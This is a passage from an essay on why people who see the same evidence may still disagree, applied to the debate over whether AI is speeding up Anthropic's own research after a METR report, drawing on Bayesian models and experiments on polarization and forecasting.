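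*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) points out that the system card of 9 November and the prospectus of 10 November are compatible. The card assesses one model, while the prospectus concerns the models and the overall rate of progress that Anthropic expects. The announcement that the company has met its threshold is therefore a weaker signal than it sounds. It is a forecast, and Ruth and Carl cannot see the evidence behind it. A company would be likely to make such a forecast under A, but it might also make one under B if it had seen a steep trend and could not rule out AI as the cause.

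### Research without people

Much of the argument about METR's report concerns whether AI does research on its own and builds better versions of itself, which is a stronger claim than state A. Evidence about this claim can be poor evidence about A.

According to METR, Anthropic's research is faster mainly because AI assists people. AI can't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might. An outside test by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, is consistent with this. It gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

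This test measures whether agents can carry out a whole project, including judging which results are worth having. Its result would be much the same under A and B. If AI does people's engineering and leaves the judgement to them, research may well go faster even though an agent working alone would still fail. Two papers are also a small sample, and Anthropic's staff were using newer models by October. The rejections are evidence that AI is not about to replace researchers, but they are very weak evidence about whether it is speeding them up.

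In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the feedback loop into three stages. A higher capabilities index means more research labour from AI, which increases total research effort, which raises the index again. Someone who credits AI with the faster trend should conclude that the first stage is stronger than expected, because a moderate rise in the index brought a lot of useful labour. Someone who doubts AI's role should conclude that the last stage is stronger than expected, because progress has become easier to make, for example through reinforcement learning. Davidson argues that anyone who accepts the faster trend has to revise one stage or the other upwards. If so, Ruth cannot accept the 1.9 figure, deny AI's role and keep her old view of the loop.

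Ruth could still attribute a steeper trend to hiring, which adds to total effort without changing the strength of any stage. If Anthropic grew its research staff faster than she had assumed, the trend could steepen while each stage stayed as weak as she thought. METR had data on headcount, but Bot Mutiny's summary doesn't describe what they showed.

Davidson also thinks that the doubling rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. Some economists have argued that extra research labour is nearly useless without extra computers to run experiments on. That can't be true if labour from AI doubled the pace while training compute grew no faster than before. But this conclusion assumes that AI labour caused the doubling. If AI's share is only 20%, extra labour raised the pace by about a tenth, which is compatible with strong bottlenecks. Davidson allows that computing power could become a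 bottleneck later. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, but it is not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

Naam doubts that the loop can take off and estimates that it is 5 to 10 times too weak. A simple version of the loop shows why this is compatible with state A. The loop sustains itself if each unit of progress leads to at least one more. If it is five times too weak, one unit leads to another 0.2, which leads to 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25. If it is ten times too weak, the total is 1.11. A loop that dies out can therefore still make progress 11% to 25% faster. A person can be nearly certain whether AI is speeding up its own development while having little idea whether the process will run away, or vice versa.

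### Evidence that most people cannot see

METR submitted a version of its report that was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of evidence it had seen but could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

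The 2016 theorem assumes that both people watch the same public signals, but because of the redactions, Ruth and Carl now see a conclusion instead of the evidence for it. Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that neither person treats another's opinion as evidence, but here an opinion is most of what Ruth and Carl have. METR accepts that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

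How much the verdict changes someone's view depends on how much she trusts METR to have weighed the evidence well. Suppose a reliable team has a 0.9 probability of concluding that the acceleration is mostly due to AI if A holds, and a 0.1 probability if B holds. An unreliable team has a 0.6 probability of concluding this in either case. Ruth and Carl both initially give A a probability of 0.3.

| | Carl | Ruth |
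|---|---|---|
| Probability that METR's judgement is reliable | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Probability of the verdict if A holds | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Probability of the verdict if B holds | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Likelihood ratio | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Posterior for A | 0.71 | 0.44 |

There are reasons to trust METR and some to hesitate. METR takes donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the project, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. None of this suggests that METR got the answer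 wrong, but Ruth and Carl have to judge how much it matters without a record of similar investigations to help them.

Carl and Ruth may interpret the redactions differently. Carl may think that Anthropic would not hide so much unless the evidence of AI's help was striking. Ruth may think that a company has more reason to hide a new training method, which rivals could copy, than its staff's heavy use of Claude, which it advertises. If she is right, heavy redaction is slight evidence that something other than AI is driving the trend. The "roadmap for others to go faster" that McCandlish wanted to keep from rivals, in the statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, could contain either kind of secret.

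Publishing the redacted evidence would restore the theorem's assumption, but it might not bring agreement. METR states that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it into an overall conclusion. The METR team still disagreed substantially after eleven weeks with the same records. Readers with less time and less help from Anthropic's staff are unlikely to do better, although some might notice an explanation the team missed.

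More reports of this kind would have the same weakness as repeated reports from one developer. If Ruth doubts METR's judgement, a second verdict by the same team from the same kind of hidden evidence adds little. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, which would come from different judges, but they would also have different interests. thezvi would like Congress to subpoena the full evidence, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Members of Congress would then see what METR saw, but unless they published it, Ruth and Carl would only have another verdict to weigh.

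## Whether people who see the same evidence come to agree

METR's researchers spent eleven weeks with the same records at Anthropic and still disagreed about how to interpret them. One team's experience isn't enough to tell how common such disagreement is. Economists have looked for it in laboratory experiments and in the records of professional forecasters. AI forecasters also have a record, though a shorter one.

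### Two clues that mean little apart

Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, asked 48 students to bet on the contents of an urn with two compartments. One held red and green balls, three of one colour and one of the other. The second held black and white balls in the same proportions. The students had to guess whether the majority colours matched, with red counted as matching black and green as matching white.

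Each student privately saw one ball from the red-and-green compartment. Then all six students in a group saw the same 14 balls. They placed bets after every draw, and each extra bet cost more than the last, so the number of bets a student placed reflected how likely they thought a match was.

Suppose Ruth's private ball is red and Carl's is green. Neither ball is evidence for or against a match, because Ruth and Carl know nothing yet about the other compartment. The public balls then all come from the black-and-white compartment, and most of them are black.

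| Surplus of black balls | Ruth's probability of a match | Carl's probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Endless | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Each surplus black ball moves them further apart, although they agree completely about what it means for the black-and-white compartment. Reports about AI could have the same effect. Ruth and Carl might agree that Claude writes more and more code, but if Carl's experience suggests that a shortage of code held research back and Ruth's suggests that it didn't, each report will move them further apart.

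In half of the 24 games, the public balls came only from the black-and-white compartment, and students with different private balls disagreed more often as the game went on. In the other half, the balls came from both compartments, so the data covered both unknowns, and disagreement became rarer as the game went on.

Before the last bet of each game, the students saw how many bets all six had placed on each answer. Students who trusted the others to reason as well as they did could have worked out roughly what the others had seen, and everyone should then have agreed. Students still disagreed in 9 of the 24 games. Of the 144 final bets, 16 went against the majority, although the majority was right in 21 games. Practice didn't help, since the number of students who bet against the majority rose from two in the first game to five in the second and nine in the third.

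On average, the students gave their own earlier bets more than twice the weight they gave other people's. Most of this came from a fifth of the students, who gave their own bets about ten times the weight. These students had already favoured one answer after the first ball, when nobody had any reason to. The rest gave their own bets about one and a half times the weight, which is close enough to equal weight to be chance.

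Students who knew that others made mistakes were right to discount the others' bets somewhat. Still, the students learned more readily from balls they saw themselves than from conclusions other people had drawn. Readers of METR's redacted report have mostly conclusions to go on, so the result suggests that those with views of their own will give METR's verdict less weight than it deserves. This is a large extrapolation from an experiment with coloured balls, especially because METR's researchers know far more than their readers, whereas the students all had equally good information.

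### When people have to interpret a report

Many reports about AI are ambiguous. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) describes people who interpret an ambiguous report, remember only their interpretation, and then update their beliefs as if the report had been clear. They count their existing opinion twice, once when they interpret the report and again when they update.

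In their example, a clear report points to the true state two thirds of the time. Ambiguous reports are equally common under A and B, so a person who followed Bayes' rule would ignore them. Suppose Carl begins with a probability of 0.75 for A and Ruth with 0.25. They both see the same ten reports. Three clearly favour A, two clearly favour B and five are ambiguous.

| | Carl | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
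| Before the reports | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After the reports, by Bayes' rule | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| After the reports, if they interpret first and forget the ambiguity | 0.995 | 0.02 |

By Bayes' rule, Carl and Ruth both move slightly towards A. If they interpret the reports first, Carl remembers eight for A and two for B, while Ruth remembers three for A and seven for B.

Endless data can make this worse. Suppose A is true and two thirds of clear reports support it, but Ruth leans towards B and counts every ambiguous report as support for B. If a quarter of all reports are ambiguous, the clear reports for A make up half of the total. If more than a quarter are ambiguous, most of what she remembers will favour B, and she may become ever more certain of the wrong answer. If clear reports were right 75% of the time, as in the standard case, the threshold would be a third. Carl could meanwhile become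 certain of A, so the two could end up nearly sure of opposite answers. In most examples in the 2016 paper, by contrast, one person becomes nearly certain while the other stays in doubt.

This way of reading is reasonable for someone who has to act on each report at once, because her current opinion is her best guess about what the report means. Fryer and colleagues show that a patient person does better to assign ambiguous reports to A or B at random at first, and to trust her own reading only after she has learned enough.

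They tested the idea on 608 people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Participants gave their opinions, on a scale from −8 to 8, on whether human activity causes rising temperatures and whether the death penalty deters murder. They then read six short summaries of real research on each question. Pilot readers had judged two of the six strongly in favour, two strongly against, and two in between. Participants rated each summary from memory, then gave their opinion again.

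People's opinions affected their ratings of the summaries, with a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations between opposite ends of the opinion scale. On each topic, 32.9% of participants ended up further from the average opinion than they started, and 55.1% did so on at least one of the two topics.

On each topic, two thirds of the participants did not move away from the average, so the second number does not mean that most people polarized on either one. If a third of people moved away on each topic independently, about 55% would do so at least once. The spread of opinions grew measurably for climate change but not for the death penalty. Some of the movement may also be noise, because people who answer the same question twice on such a fine scale often give slightly different answers, and the experiment had no comparison group who answered twice without reading the summaries.

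One result also conflicts with the researchers' model. Participants' opinions influenced how they rated summaries that agreed with them, but had little measurable effect on their ratings of summaries that disagreed. Fryer and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold in larger samples, but if it does, people may read opposing evidence more accurately than supporting evidence.

The experiment follows a famous 1979 study by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, in which students with opposing views on the death penalty moved further apart after reading the same research. That study had only 48 students, chosen for their strong views, so the effect may be weaker in a broader group. Psychologists have since found polarization on subjects including nuclear power and the assassination of John F. Kennedy, although one 1996 study found that only some participants polarized. More recent research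 by the psychologist Stephanie Anglin suggests that people are more open to changing their beliefs than psychologists had thought, provided the evidence is of high quality, according to HWS News' *Conflicting Evidence May Not Change Minds but Strong Evidence Can* (2025).

### Sources of unknown reliability

The 2016 theorem depends on doubt about how signals arise, and two experiments introduce a similar doubt directly. In the first, *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* (Epstein and Halevy, 2020), about 150 people at the University of Toronto bet on the colour of a ball from an urn. The urn was equally likely to hold nine red balls and one black or one red and nine black. The researchers measured how good each participant thought the bet was by offering a choice between it and plain lotteries with different chances of winning.

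The researchers then gave participants a clue by drawing one ball from a copy of the urn, to which they had added equal numbers of red and black balls. The control group knew that the researchers had added five of each colour. The other group knew only that they had added either none or 45 of each. If they added none, drawing a red ball raises the probability that a bet on red will win from 0.50 to 0.82. If they added 45 of each, the probability rises only to 0.53.

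Epstein and Halevy used a test that doesn't depend on how much a person trusts the clue. A person's present belief should equal the average of her possible future beliefs. Someone who values the bet at 0.50 before the clue and at 0.66 after a red ball should therefore value it at 0.34 after a black one. In the control group, 47% of people came within 2.5 percentage points of passing this test. In the group with the doubtful clue, 31% did.

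The doubtful clue is also harder to think about, so some people may have made more mistakes. Epstein and Halevy therefore removed everyone who had given contradictory choices or had moved in the wrong direction after a clue. Among the 92 who remained, 64% of the control group passed the test, compared with 40% of the other group. The doubtful clue made people more likely to value the bet less on average after receiving a clue, but also more likely to value it more.

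Most people in the group with the doubtful clue reacted weakly to it, whichever colour they saw. This could be reasonable for someone who suspected that the researchers had added the 90 balls, as Epstein and Halevy point out. (These numbers are from their 2020 draft, and a journal published the final version in 2024.)

In *Learning from Unknown Information Sources*, Yucheng Liang (2025) compared how people react to sources whose accuracy might be high or low and to sources of medium accuracy. Under standard theory, a single report from a source that is equally likely to be right 90% or 50% of the time should count as much as one from a source that is right 70% of the time. People in the experiment reacted less to the uncertain sources, especially when the news was good. Stock prices followed the same pattern, reacting less to earnings forecasts by analysts with no track record.

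People discount signals of unknown reliability by more than Bayes' rule recommends, but it is less clear which people do so. In his dissertation, Yucheng Liang found that people's reactions to uncertain sources were unrelated to how they valued bets with uncertain odds. Epstein and Halevy found a strong connection between a similar pair of attitudes, so a person's general dislike of uncertainty may not reliably predict how they will treat an unproven source.

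Discounting does not by itself prevent agreement. Suppose Ruth halves the strength of every report in the standard case, so that a favourable one multiplies her odds by 1.7 instead of 3. She will still reach the same confidence, but she will need twice as many reports. Discounting only one kind of report is more harmful. If she halves the strength of favourable reports and counts unfavourable ones in full, she will become certain of B even if 60% of reports are favourable, because she needs two favourable reports to cancel one unfavourable one. It is doubtful that Liang's finding implies she would do this, since people may not regard evidence that AI is speeding up its own development as good news.

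Neither experiment shows whether more data would have closed the gaps. The difference between a source of uncertain accuracy and one of medium accuracy matters only with repeated reports. Five reports that all favour A give a likelihood ratio of about 69 if they come from the 70% source. The ratio is about 20 if they come from the source that is right either 90% or 50% of the time, because a source that is guessing could also produce five matching reports. The doubt that prevents agreement in the 2016 paper also matters more as reports accumulate, so an experiment with one clue can show only how people respond at first.

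### Economic forecasters and investors

The record for professional forecasters is longer. In *Why do forecasters disagree?* (2010), Andrew Patton and Allan Timmermann studied surveys in which economists repeatedly forecast US growth and inflation. If the economists disagreed mainly because they had different information, their forecasts should differ most just before the figures come out, when private information is most useful, and least for the distant future, which nobody knows much about.

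Patton and Timmermann found that forecasters disagreed most about the more distant future and that their disagreement shrank as the date approached. Forecasters who were more optimistic than the rest in one period also tended to remain so. Patton and Timmermann concluded that differences in information couldn't explain these patterns and that forecasters start from different priors or use different models. Disagreement was also greater in recessions, when forecasters seemed to rely more on their prior beliefs.

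These forecasters' disagreement is harder to explain than disagreement in the laboratory, because they learn the answers. They see each year's growth figure and can compare it with what they predicted. They also share a definition of what they are forecasting, which people who argue about AI often lack. Their disagreement about any single year does shrink as evidence about that year comes in, but they then disagree about the next one. This may be because the economy changes and forecasters can always attribute a failed forecast to a special cause. Some forecasters may also want to stand out, in which case their published numbers differ more than their beliefs.

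In *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets* (1995), Eugene Kandel and Neil Pearson studied trading around company earnings announcements, when all investors see the same number at the same moment. If they all interpreted it the same way, heavy trading should come with a change in price. Kandel and Pearson found that trading is unusually heavy around announcements even when the price hardly moves, which makes sense if some investors read the news as good and others as bad.

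They also used analysts' forecasts. Suppose one analyst expects a company to earn $1.00 a share next year and another expects $1.20. After an announcement, the first lowers her forecast to $0.90 and the second raises his to $1.30. If both thought the announcement pointed to the same figure, each would have moved towards it, but no figure is both below $1.00 and above $1.20. They must have interpreted the announcement differently, or learned something else at the same time.

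Kandel and Pearson explained the pattern by assuming that people have different likelihoods, which also keeps Ruth and Carl from agreeing in the 2016 paper. However, a difference in likelihoods on the day of an announcement may disappear over the next year. Kandel and Pearson's evidence shows that professionals read the same number differently, but not that they continue to do so indefinitely.

### People who forecast AI

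For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI might cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned participants were specialists, and most of the sceptics were forecasters with strong records on other subjects. They spent weeks exchanging arguments and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds.

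At the end, the median forecast was 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the sceptics, and neither group had moved far towards the other. The participants also estimated how much they would change their forecasts depending on the answers to questions that would be settled by 2030. They expected the answer to one of the best of these questions to narrow the gap by about one percentage point out of 20.

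That last number is especially relevant because the 2016 paper is about the effect people expect evidence to have before they see it. These participants expected a good piece of evidence to leave most of their disagreement in place. But this was a single question, and nobody asked what they expected from all the evidence that might ever appear. The two sides were also arguing about a catastrophe many decades away, and people could agree that AI is speeding up its own development while disagreeing about whether that will end in disaster. The study took place before most of the evidence in the present dispute existed, so it only shows how such arguments went then.

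Forecasts have moved more since models improved. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tracks Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's forecasts for an *automated coder*, which they define as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Within three months, Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In the next update, before METR's November report, the AI Futures Project said its forecasts were only slightly earlier but that it felt somewhat more confident in them.

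This is a rare case in which people published the size of the change. It is weak evidence that people with different views converge, because Kokotajlo and Lifland work together on the same model. The original model also relied on METR's time horizons to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, so someone who doubts those horizons has reason to doubt the change.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives reasons for a similar change. Two models released in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, did much better than the writer had expected. The writer saw little reason to revise a forecast, since some models are bound to be large jumps. When the next models also beat expectations, chance became a less likely explanation. Evidence normally accumulates this way, but Ruth could accept the same results and conclude, for example, that companies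 had become better at training models for tasks that are easy to check.

METR's November report was a chance to see how people respond to one new piece of shared evidence, even if they saw only part of it. thezvi writes that it led many people to expect faster progress. The clearest change was at METR itself. For others, the public record is much less precise:

| Who | Before the report | After the report |
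|---|---|---|
| METR's team | Expected no substantial acceleration | About twice the earlier pace |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year | No new figure |
| thezvi | Already expected fast progress | "Minor updates" towards faster progress and fewer bottlenecks |
| Sam McCandlish of Anthropic | Had access to the company's own data | Many of METR's conclusions match his own |

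People whose views were already closest to METR's conclusion changed them least, as one would expect if the report brought opinions together. thezvi argues that anyone who had to revise their forecast a lot had made a mistake earlier, but a large revision doesn't prove that. If the evidence was really surprising, someone with a sensible forecast would also have had to change it.

The comparison with Greenblatt depends on the definitions. If his range of 1.15 to 1.3 referred to AI's contribution, it should be compared with 1.61, the figure implied by METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. If AI's share is 20%, its contribution is 1.10, below his range. So his estimate could have been too low or too high, even if METR measured the acceleration correctly.

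People who say they now expect faster progress may also have different events in mind. Kokotajlo's date is for AI that a company would choose over its engineers. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extended Anthropic's own figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. thezvi discusses full recursive self-improvement, which a simple extrapolation puts less than a year away. All three forecasts could move earlier even if the forecasters still disagreed about how AI affects research now.

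### How far these studies are from the theorem

None of these studies tests the 2016 result directly, because the theorem concerns endless evidence and the longest experiment had 15 draws. Even fifteen years of forecasts can't show where beliefs eventually settle. People with only slight doubts may also nearly agree for a long time before those doubts divide them, so a study in which people converged would not refute the theorem.

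People don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. Students at Toronto didn't follow it even when they knew a clue's strength, so their beliefs about a clue of uncertain strength couldn't show how Bayesians would respond to it. Such people could disagree because they use different likelihoods, make errors, or give their own evidence too much weight, as Andreoni and Mylovanov's students did.

Andreoni and Mylovanov point out a further limitation of laboratory experiments. They gave everyone the same starting beliefs by showing them the urns. To study people with different priors, they would have had to deceive participants or select them for beliefs they had acquired elsewhere. Controlling the evidence also removes the doubts that matter in real disputes. But when experimenters use real disputes, they can't say what the correct response would have been. Fryer and colleagues, for example, used beliefs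 that people already held, and so couldn't know the right way to read a summary.

Testing what people expect to happen would be easier, because asymptotic agreement is a belief held in advance and researchers could ask about it before any evidence arrives. *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026) reports a similar experiment. Participants expected new information to move someone with a different prior towards their own view, as Kartik, Lee and Suen's theorem predicts. When two people shared a prior, neither expected the information to move the other in a particular direction. But participants adjusted their expectations too little for the quality of the information.

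If this holds outside the laboratory, Ruth and Carl will each expect the next report to persuade the other, and will expect a weak report to be almost as persuasive as a strong one. When a weak report fails to persuade Carl, Ruth may conclude that he is being stubborn, although she should have expected it to have little effect.

### Whether lasting disagreement is a sign of bias

When people see the same evidence and still disagree, observers often conclude that they are biased. In politics, for example, researchers have taken the failure of rival partisans to agree as evidence that they respond to news with bias. The political scientist John Bullock argues against this in *Partisan Bias and the Bayesian Ideal in the Study of Public Opinion* (2009). The inference assumes that people who follow Bayes' rule must agree more as they learn, which he shows is a misunderstanding of the rule.

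Two people can fail to agree even when they interpret the evidence in the same way. Suppose Ruth and Carl are estimating how fast a company is improving its models compared with the past. Ruth estimates 1.1 times and is fairly sure, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Carl estimates 1.3 times but is very unsure, with a standard deviation of 1. They both see a measurement of 2.0 and think its typical error is 0.5.

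| Measurements, averaging 2.0 | Ruth's estimate | Carl's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.86 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 0.02 |

Both move towards the measurement, and Carl moves much further because he was less certain. The gap between them more than triples, though neither has made an error. Someone who checked on them after one measurement might wrongly call one of them biased. In this example they agree after hundreds of measurements, but the models in earlier sections include reasons why people might not, such as different trust in a source or different views on a side question.

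So if Ruth and Carl still disagree in 2030, their disagreement alone won't show that either of them was biased, or that they were rational. Fryer and colleagues point out that no experiment can rule out Bayes' rule, because one can always imagine a prior that would have led a person to her conclusion. For example, someone who dismisses every unwelcome report as unreliable can claim to have expected unreliable reports all along. If Bayes' rule can accommodate any belief after any evidence, being consistent with it is only weak evidence that someone reasoned well.

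We can catch some errors without knowing who is right. Epstein and Halevy's test compares a person only with herself: if her future beliefs don't average out to her present one, she has made a mistake somewhere. We can also check whether the order of the evidence matters. If Ruth and Carl believe that the order of the reports carries no information, each should reach the same conclusion whichever report they read first. People who pre-screen their sources reach different conclusions depending on the order.

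The most useful check in the dispute about AI would be for Ruth and Carl to write down their likelihoods before seeing the evidence. In the earlier example, Ruth gave an eightfold rise in code a probability of 0.4 if AI wasn't speeding up its own development. If she had written this down before Anthropic published the figure, nobody could accuse her of inventing it to protect her opinion. If she had written 0.05 and raised it only after seeing the figure, she would need to explain the change, though she might have learned something real about how easily agents produce code. Such records would not make Ruth and Carl agree, but they would help an outsider tell a difference in likelihoods from an excuse.
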